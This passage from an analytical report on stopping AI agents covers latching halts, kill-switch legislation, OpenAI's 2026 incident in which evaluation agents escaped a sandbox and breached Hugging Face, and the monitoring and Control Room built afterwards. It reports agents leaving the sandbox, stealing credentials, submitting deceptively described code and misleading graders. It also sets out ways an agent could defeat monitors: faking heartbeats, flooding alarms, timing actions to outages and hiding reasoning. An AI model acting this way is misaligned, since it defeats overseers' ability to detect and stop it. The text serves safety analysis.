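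Like a guard, the verifier can be much simpler than the agent it checks. Lu acknowledges that this advantage does not apply to every kind of safety check, and that a successful result covers only the conditions checked. The verifier should run after an emergency stop rather than delay it.

An agent's silence may only mean that a link is broken, so the verifier needs direct measurements, such as the list of processes on each machine, the network traffic and the number of requests reaching the model. Checking these once may not be enough, because a copying job scheduled for midnight does not appear among the processes running at noon. The verifier therefore also has to read the schedules and, if they may be incomplete, keep watching for at least a day.

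If the verifier finds something still running, or cannot confirm that everything has stopped, the operator can widen the halt, just as a power grid disconnects a larger section when a breaker fails. If stopping the session fails, the operator can stop the job, then cut the machine's network connection, and finally switch the machine off. Setting a time limit for each step in advance prevents people from repeating a command that does not work.

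### Latching and reset

A halt latches if it stays in force after the alarm clears, until someone deliberately resets it. Without a latch, a halt can undo itself, because a stopped agent no longer does anything suspicious, so the alarm clears and the agent starts again. If the alarm takes 20 seconds to appear and clears 40 seconds later, the agent runs for 20 minutes in every hour, even though the alarm goes off every time it runs.

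Emergency stop buttons on machinery latch for the same reason. The button stays in until someone releases it, and releasing it only permits a restart. Restarting the machine takes a separate command, which protects a worker who is still inside when a colleague releases the button.

On power grids, whether a trip latches depends on the kind of fault. Lightning causes many faults on overhead lines, and these often disappear once the current stops, so utilities commonly let the breaker close again automatically after a short pause. A fault inside a transformer rarely clears on its own, so a lockout relay usually holds the breakers open until someone resets it by hand.

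The same distinction applies to AI agents. If an agent stopped only because its link to the monitor failed, it can reasonably resume once the link has been steady for a while and the monitor has checked what happened in the meantime. If it stopped because the monitor detected an attempt to steal a password, waiting does not remove the cause, so the halt should latch.

The agent must not be able to reset the halt, and neither should other agents that help with the work. In Lu's design, human evaluators decide whether a test can resume. They first check the configuration and review any saved memory or files that the agent will use again. Otherwise the agent might start by rereading the instructions that led to the halt.

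It also matters who decides whether to restart. An engineer with a deadline has a reason to treat an alarm as false. The user may be the right person to restart a paused coding session, because the possible harm is limited and the user knows the task. An operator could require approval from someone outside the team that runs a training run before restarting it after a halt. In its earlier guidance, from May 2026, the NCSC asks organisations to settle before deployment who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. Organisations could also settle then who can restart it.

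A halt ordered by the US government in June 2026 illustrates a reset on evidence. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which shows how a missing technical ability can make a halt much wider than the order behind it. According to Perez, access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. Anthropic disputed that the halt was necessary, arguing that the weakness was narrow and already known.

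### What the law requires and proposes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), deployers, the organisations that use such a system, must suspend its use if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines.

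Article 14 refers to a safe state but does not define it for any particular system. Perez finds that the Act also does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence the order requires, or when operation may resume. The stop button does not have to be automatic, so a system with a button and a trained supervisor could arguably comply even if the harm was complete before the supervisor read the alarm.

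The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create one. It would cover a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

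Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

The department could also order a halt after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, and the company would carry out the order.

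The bill sets rules for confirming a halt but no conditions for lifting the order once the danger has passed. The company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and officials must verify this through audits, operating data or inspections. The company must also preserve the model's weights and records. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill's list of required abilities does not mention programs that an agent has already started.

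The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's servers, but the unreleased model would still be a problem because the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others.

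Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. His doubt about speed is well founded for emergency orders, because the department must first establish that an incident has occurred and consult two other parts of the government. It applies less to the duty to maintain the ability to stop, because a company could use that ability at once without an order. Whether a legal minimum would lower standards depends on how much companies would do without one.

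A rival Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block the request. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would cover ordinary uses such as software that checks prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue limits would exclude most such products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, also describes a ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and reports that none of the three proposals had a date for a vote.

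In late November Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that he wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan support in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

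Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" leads lawmakers to the wrong problem, because a switch determines only what someone can stop. The law must also settle who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts in that decision. These questions are easy for an escalator, because anyone can recognise the danger and press the button. Control of an AI agent may be spread among the developer, a cloud company and the customer, and if one of them halts it, the activity may continue elsewhere. Perez surveyed 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt or when operation may resume.

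Perez also examined about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that the system was not stopped in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene against deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores but lacked clear legal authority, while for vehicles, robots and AI agents the technical means were mostly missing. If that is right, a law that only grants authority to stop agents would do little, but a duty to build the means of stopping them would address the larger gap.

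The 80% figure does not measure how often halts fail. A database of harms seldom includes cases in which a halt prevented all harm, and after an incident such as a single deepfake, there may be no running system to halt. Two language models classified the incidents, and although they came from different developers, they may share some mistakes.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever someone could halt it, and a public emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on, such as cloud computing. Both could fail, or come too late for a disaster that unfolds faster than an agency can gather evidence, so the proposal also includes backup channels for the halt and fallback systems that do not depend on AI. The fallback systems would let a hospital, for example, keep working while its AI system was off.

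## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the halting system built after it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had the authority to stop its own agents and its staff were receiving alerts about them, but the company did not halt the tests until about seven weeks after one of its teams first saw agents using the internet without permission. During those weeks, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The agents behind the breach were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into flawed software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without internet access and meant to keep the agents separate from one another. It had switched off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. They found ways to leave each other messages on it and to reach the internet through it.

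Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI notes in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. The agents wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

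### The signals before the halt

In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with several cases of forbidden internet access. This was a failure of interpretation rather than coverage, because people saw the behaviour but nobody treated it as a reason to stop. What the team saw was also forgotten or never passed on. OpenAI acknowledges that when a more serious alarm came in July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or what it meant.

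On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run need not stop, and it continued because the default was to keep working unless someone decided otherwise. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, and they kept it for another eight days.

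Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The responders repaired the service but did not recognise that the agents' behaviour was also a problem, which was another failure of interpretation. The model mainly responsible had been trained while the earlier message board was in use. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and started a new board later that day. A latched halt might have kept the tests off for longer if a rule had required someone to explain the agents' behaviour before lifting it.

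OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from its own systems between the restart and 19 July, although agents breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. This was mainly because OpenAI monitored agents' written reasoning only in the work it considered riskiest, such as major training runs and internal coding agents. The reasoning of the agents in the attack contained plenty that a monitor could have flagged. METR quotes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent found another way out and no halt followed.

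Without a halt, the attack grew. METR found that many more agents joined the board as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many ended at once. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the runs ended for some reason other than someone detecting the attack.

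Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected.

METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so the account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided before and after those dates comes from OpenAI alone. The account is unflattering enough to be credible, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

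### The halt of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the security tool flagged unusual requests involving account permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained control of a machine outside their container. Coverage was good enough to raise the alarm, and staff eventually interpreted it correctly. The weakness was again the default, which let the agents keep running during the investigation.

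In the first hours of 20 July, after the runs had been stopped, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By the end of the day OpenAI had blocked new launches of ExploitGym. Staff reported on 23 July that all work involving the model family chiefly responsible had stopped, but six days later they found another version of the model and shut it down too.

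On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the package service during runs that had since ended. A halt that stopped only the original agents would have left those keys for others to find.

### Monitoring and pause rules from August

OpenAI announced new rules on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The new monitoring works in stages:

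1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step.
2. If a detector flags something, the system passes the case to automated investigators. These use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events.
3. If the concern stands, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing.
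4. If the case looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night.
5. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alarm is false.

The detectors could not page people directly because they make so many checks. A detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless token in 100,000 would raise about ten false flags in a session of a million tokens.

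The last step reverses the default that kept the June run going. This has the greatest effect when staff are unsure. Suppose they can reach the conclusions in this table within half an hour.

| Alarm | Sure it is genuine | Unsure | Sure it is false | Halted if staff must decide to stop | Halted unless staff clear the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| False | 5% | 35% | 60% | 5% | 40% |

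Reversing the default cuts the share of genuine alarms that fail to trigger a halt from 50% to 5%, but raises the share of false alarms that trigger one from 5% to 40%. OpenAI can tolerate that increase only if few false alarms reach the final stage.

In June, staff considered whether the run had to stop. Under the August rule, they would instead have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because they had already confirmed that agents were using the package service to move through the network. If the alert had received the highest priority, the rule would have called for a pause.

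If both half-hour steps take their full time, the pause comes an hour after a concern surfaces, on top of any delay in noticing the behaviour. A capable agent can do a lot in an hour. Early on 11 July, stolen credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 29 minutes after a malicious file was uploaded to Hugging Face. In an earlier test that OpenAI described in July, a model designed for long tasks took an hour to find a hole in its sandbox and post its results on a public website. The rule therefore works best when the monitor catches an agent while it is still preparing.

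The halting system also depends on someone answering the page. In August OpenAI was still working on software that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond within a short time. Until that software works, an evaluation keeps running when nobody answers, just as a system designed to continue on loss of signal keeps running when its monitoring link breaks.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, which determines the overall overhead. If OpenAI monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, the overhead would be about 10% of the total.

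On 7 August OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of Astra, a model then in development that it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. The monitoring now covers all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and evaluations. OpenAI says that a warning sign in Astra's reasoning triggers a security response, which can interrupt high-risk activity.

### How much the replay proves

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Even if staff had used their full half hour, a pause would have come at least 29 hours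 before the breach.

The result makes it likely that the lack of alerts from 8 to 18 July was due to missing coverage rather than difficulty in recognising the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different incident, because OpenAI ran the test itself and, during its investigation, had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved.

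A fair test would also count false alarms. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a monitor has to distinguish these attacks from forbidden ones. OpenAI has published a detection time for the replay but no corresponding false alarm rate.

METR's findings do not settle the matter, because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. METR also worked under an agreement that let OpenAI remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report notes.

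Even in the replay, the alert may not have come as early as possible. OpenAI's report dates the agents' escape from the sandbox's inner machine to 9 July. If the replay refers to that escape, agents had already been reaching the internet through the package service since 8 July.

The claim also covers only detection. Nobody can test what staff would have decided after being paged, and in June an alert reached staff but did not lead to a halt. The reversed default is a reason to expect a different decision, but it was not in force during any of the earlier alerts.

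OpenAI's monitoring system had an unplanned test on 20 September, when a model exploited a configuration error during training to reach the internet. According to Business Today, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than the rules require. These figures again come from OpenAI, but the monitors were watching a training run in progress rather than a recording.

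Detection was quick, but the halt may not have gone as smoothly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. If so, the weak point in September was the mechanism for stopping the model.

### AI models that read other models' reasoning

Much of the new system relies on AI models reading what other AI models write. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

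The models doing the reading can also be wrong. METR had six working days at OpenAI to go through about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' sessions, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, raised this problem when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One of them quoted a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. An AI reviewer summarised the episode without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI reviewer to check the summary. The second reviewer suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour look too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR found no specific evidence that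 either reviewer had understated the deception on purpose. It did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

Another reader warned that one employee may have to handle alerts about hundreds or thousands of agents, and would probably read summaries instead of full records. If the model writing the summaries is too lenient, a genuine alarm may look false. Staff could then cancel the pause, because OpenAI's rule allows this when there is a convincing explanation.

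This weakness is plausible, but the evidence is one episode from an investigation, and nobody has measured how often OpenAI's automated investigators make the same mistake. METR's reviewers were also reconstructing a complicated event, which is harder than deciding whether an agent has crossed a stated boundary. OpenAI's detectors on internal activity do not depend on the agent's text, but they only pass cases to the investigators. If an investigator wrongly dismisses a case, the detector's warning never reaches a person. An operator could guard against this by having people review a random sample of dismissed cases, or by using investigators from another developer.

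### From paging people to stopping automatically

OpenAI already had a session monitor that paused agents before any investigation. When OpenAI described the monitor on 20 July, the company had been using it for several weeks, so it was probably running on some agents while other, unmonitored agents attacked Hugging Face.

In August, the system used the opposite order for research runs, paging staff first and pausing the run up to half an hour later. The difference makes sense for training runs, where a needless halt is far more disruptive than a paused session. It makes less sense for an evaluation like ExploitGym, which staff can usually run again.

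On 2 September, OpenAI repeated its goal of fully autonomous shutdown in a letter to Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, two Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that Congress had sent 23 questions and that OpenAI did not hand over the logs from July. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. Without the logs, people outside the company cannot reproduce its replay or count the false alarms.

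People still made the largest decisions later that month. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching government websites had acted unexpectedly. TechSpot cites OpenAI's incident report, which links the pause to the escape on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that it was the company's second pause in three months.

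If the September escape prompted the wider halt, OpenAI stopped training five days after the monitor flagged the escape. It restarted more cautiously than it had in July. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In July, OpenAI had closed the known route out and restarted within two days, which left the agents free to look for another route.

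Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, lets monitors stop a job directly. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has a unique identifier, which a monitor can send to Control Room to have the job's requests refused. The Insider also describes the monitor as a model that can order a halt. Control Room thus provides the link between monitors and job shutdown that a fully automatic system needs, but OpenAI still has to choose how certain a monitor must be before it acts without a person.

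OpenAI put the check on each request in the software that runs the models because that software is centralised and follows only a few paths. Researchers run many jobs and often change the code, so a stop function written into each job could easily break or go missing.

The maximum delay of 35 seconds arises because the software briefly reuses stored permissions, so a job can keep receiving output after Control Room has cancelled it. Checking every request afresh would overload the service. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, but faster stopping would have made little difference on 19 July, when the agents ran for five and a half hours before anyone began to stop them. A central record of every job would probably have helped more in the following days, when staff were still looking for running versions of the model.

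OpenAI's *Control Room* states that model output also stops if the Control Room service itself goes down. When The Insider reported on the system, this rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The drawback is that one failure can stop all the research that depends on the service. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room, since the service cannot stop a job that never requests permission to run.

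Raj reports that OpenAI now also requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case before it starts. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. For a test like ExploitGym, the case might have to show that agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors cover every session and that someone can stop the run.

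An approved safety case can still be wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before July, and a case written then could have cited those tests in good faith. But the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. A safety case would be more useful for halting if it also listed the observations that would disprove it, such as any contact between agents or any internet connection. Control Room could withdraw a job's permission as soon as a monitor reported one of them. Under this rule, the team that saw forbidden internet access in late May would not have needed to judge how serious it was.

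## How an AI system that can act on the channel differs from a faulty channel

A worn relay or a mistyped threshold is a passive fault because it does not depend on what the monitored system is trying to do. An AI agent can run commands, change files and use a network, so it may be able to reach the equipment that monitors it. If the agent changes the monitoring channel in a way that serves its goal, that is interference. Many methods that work well against passive faults work less well against interference.

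*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method of accident analysis to AI. The method divides a system into a controller, the process it controls, and the sensors and actuators that connect them. Engineers would usually look for the cause of a wrong reading in the sensor, but when the controlled process contains an AI, the cause may be in the process, because an AI acting to avoid oversight could manipulate the sensor's readings.

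### Interference comes when a halt is due

In the earlier example, the system has two demands a year and a link that works 99.9% of the time. If the system keeps running when the link is lost, and the downtime comes as nine one-hour outages independent of the demands, it misses about 0.002 halts a year. Each outage has a 1 in 4,380 chance of coinciding with a demand.

Now suppose the system causes an hour-long outage on half of its demands, on top of the other nine outages. It then misses one halt every year, nearly 500 times as many as before. One outage in ten hides a demand, so halting on loss causes only nine needless halts for each missed halt it prevents. By the earlier comparison, if a needless halt costs $1,000, halting is worthwhile once a missed halt costs more than $9,000, down from about $4.4 million.

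| Share of demands on which the system cuts the link | Missed halts a year | Chance that an outage hides a demand | Needless halts per missed halt prevented by halting on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 1 in 4,380 | About 4,380 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1 in 410 | About 410 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1 in 46 | About 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 10 | 9 |

Nobody has measured this share for a real AI system. But interference can affect an operator's decision even if the operator thinks it unlikely, since a share of only 1% makes halting when the signal is lost more than ten times easier to justify.

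An agent can also benefit from an outage it did not cause. Suppose two monitors are each out of service 1% of the time, independently, so that both are out for about 53 minutes a year. A demand that arises at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling within those minutes. If an agent can see when both monitors are out and can postpone a forbidden action until then, the chance that the action falls within those minutes is close to 100%.

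These sums treat the agent's behaviour as fixed, which it may not be. Under halt on loss, cutting the link stops the agent, so an agent that had learned this would have no reason to cut it. The operator would then see nine needless halts a year and hardly any cases where the rule prevented a missed halt, and might conclude the rule was pointless. But removing the rule would make cutting the link useful to the agent again.

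### Direction and adaptation

Random noise is about as likely to set a trip bit as to clear it, whereas an agent can choose the error that suits its goal.

An AI system that can act on the channel can avoid triggering a halt-on-loss rule by imitating a healthy monitor. The receiver still gets an "all clear" on time, as it does with a hidden fault, and none of its link checks fail. Silencing an alarm would trigger the rule if the monitor's heartbeat stopped as well.

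An agent could also flood the monitor with harmless alarms just before taking a forbidden action. Sixty of them would occupy the two reviewers in the earlier example for five hours. If the agent is allowed to run until someone reviews its alarm, it would keep running while the genuine alarm waited behind the harmless ones.

The agent may gain from what happens after a halt or an outage. Suppose an operator uses a capable AI monitor and falls back on a simple password scanner when the monitor is overloaded. An agent that overloads the monitor then faces only the scanner. Claude Code's fallback offers much less of an advantage because it mostly takes abilities away from the agent. Repeated needless halts could also help an agent indirectly, if staff responded by raising the alarm threshold.

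Passive faults do not adapt to checks. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a monitor has a passive fault that would make it fail half of its tests. After ten passes in a row, the chance of such a fault falls to about 1 in 9,200. If the operator instead thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is tampering with the monitor only during real work, the monitor would pass all ten tests either way, and the chance of tampering stays at 10%.

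This problem arises only if the agent can tell a test from real work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list that ability among the tendencies that undermine control, and call such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

An agent can adapt to a fixed limit as well. A runaway program that deletes files faster and faster will eventually exceed a cap of 190 deletions an hour. An agent that knows the cap can delete 189 files an hour indefinitely, more than 4,500 a day, without triggering the halt.

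### Who writes each signal

Authentication can confirm that a model's written reasoning came from the right sender and arrived unaltered. The reasoning can still mislead a monitor, because the monitored system wrote it.

Barrett and colleagues warn that if an agent has to authenticate stop commands itself, it could avoid a halt by manipulating the check and treating the real controller as an imposter.

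An operator can better judge how reliable a signal is by asking who writes it. The table starts with the signals an agent can falsify most easily.

| Who writes the signal | Examples | How an agent could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Written reasoning, progress reports, summaries of its own work | Write something else |
| The software around the model | Tool logs, lists of running programs, heartbeats from the agent's main program | Gain control of the software or the machine it runs on |
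| Equipment the agent cannot reach | Traffic counts from a separate network device, electricity use measured outside the computer | Keep its behaviour within the normal range, since it cannot change the record |

Detectors on internal activity fall between the first two rows. Separate software reads the activity, so the model cannot simply write a different value, but the model still produces the activity, and training can change it.

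A signal can also move up the table if an agent gains more access. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and make it show a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gained administrator access to its environment and changed it, and the training process rewarded the agent. The surrounding software would normally have recorded the timestamp, but in this case the agent set it. The agent did this to complete the task as written, and nothing in the account suggests that it was trying to deceive a monitor.

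The signals hardest to falsify are often the least informative. A meter outside a computer can show that a model is running, but not whether it is repairing a program or planting a weakness in it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Discarding the reasoning because the model writes it would therefore make monitoring much less effective.

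The operator can instead treat suspicious reasoning as stronger evidence of misbehavior than unsuspicious reasoning is of good behavior. An agent that writes that it is about to steal a password is probably not making it up, because it would seldom gain by doing so. If network logs show a forbidden connection but the agent's reasoning describes an innocent purpose, cancelling the halt because of that description would let the monitored system overrule a more reliable signal.

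### Accidents, training and interference

A monitored system can damage its own monitoring channel by accident. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded the package service by using it heavily. If the agents' logs had passed through the same service, the outage could have cut off monitoring too.

Accidents of this kind can still happen when monitoring is needed. The agents' heavy use included messages on a board they were not supposed to have, so the service was most likely to fail when there was most to monitor. So an operator who establishes that an outage was accidental cannot assume it was independent of the agents' behaviour.

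Training can alter a signal without any action by the agent. In reinforcement learning, a grader often scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the grader can read a model's reasoning and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it is cheating. The model may learn to cheat less, or it may learn to cheat just as often but write about it less, because either change raises its score.

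An operator could easily mistake the second outcome for the first. Suppose a model cheats in 100 sessions out of 10,000 and mentions it in its reasoning in 80 of them. If training leaves the cheating unchanged but reduces the mentions to 20, a monitor that relies on the reasoning raises 75% fewer alarms. This can happen without a fault in the channel or a plan by the model to hide its behaviour.

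In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. OpenAI found the error with a system it built to search past training runs for such exposure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that the error did little damage.

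OpenAI found that graders that could see the reasoning disagreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access disagreed when their instructions differed slightly. Its measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, and found no effect on that measure.

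Redwood Research accepts that this makes a large effect unlikely, but argues that both measurements could have missed a narrow one. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be about 15 episodes per million. The graders' overall scores would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals.

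The reviewer estimates a probability of about 3% that the training suppressed mentions of goals like these or of other worrying behaviour, and that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. These are one person's judgements, and they depend partly on trusting OpenAI. According to the review, the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company was reporting selectively.

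Even if the narrow effect occurred, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence that the model had dangerous goals. An automatic halt that responds to particular actions might therefore work almost as well as before, but developers would have less evidence when deciding whether to give the model more freedom.

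Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the training reward. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The 8% share is more than five times OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the damage was not necessarily greater, because it also depends on how much the reasoning changed the scores.

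Preventing graders from reading the reasoning would not remove every risk of this kind. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out. Training that scores only final answers can also change how a model reasons. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reasoning may become less useful for monitoring under different training methods or data, or as models grow.

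A model's architecture can affect the signal too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it produces any text. Several experts who objected to OpenAI's use of the method worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

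Interference differs from both accidents and training effects because the agent acts on the channel to get a particular result. The agent does not have to be hostile: Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that ignores a command because it judges that obeying would make the system dangerous. The agent might even be right, as with the hospital agent halfway through a password change. But if an agent could block every halt it disagreed with, halts would work only when the agent approved of them.

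### Evidence that models interfere

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that, after obtaining answers by cheating, some models clearly tried to mislead the automatic graders by altering their own outputs or the records of their messages. OpenAI reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. It also found little evidence that the models tried to mislead human reviewers.

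This supports the distinction between records a model can write and records kept elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the logs were secure, because OpenAI could count only the attempts it observed, and a model that successfully changed a log might also have removed the evidence. OpenAI found that the models described their attempts very openly in their reasoning, which makes it less likely that many went unnoticed, but that finding depends on text the models wrote.

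OpenAI also found that the models had cheated increasingly often during the training runs before the incident. Training had rewarded some of the cheating that succeeded. A passive fault may worsen as a part wears out, but helping the system complete a task does not make the fault more common. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the systems meant to control them.

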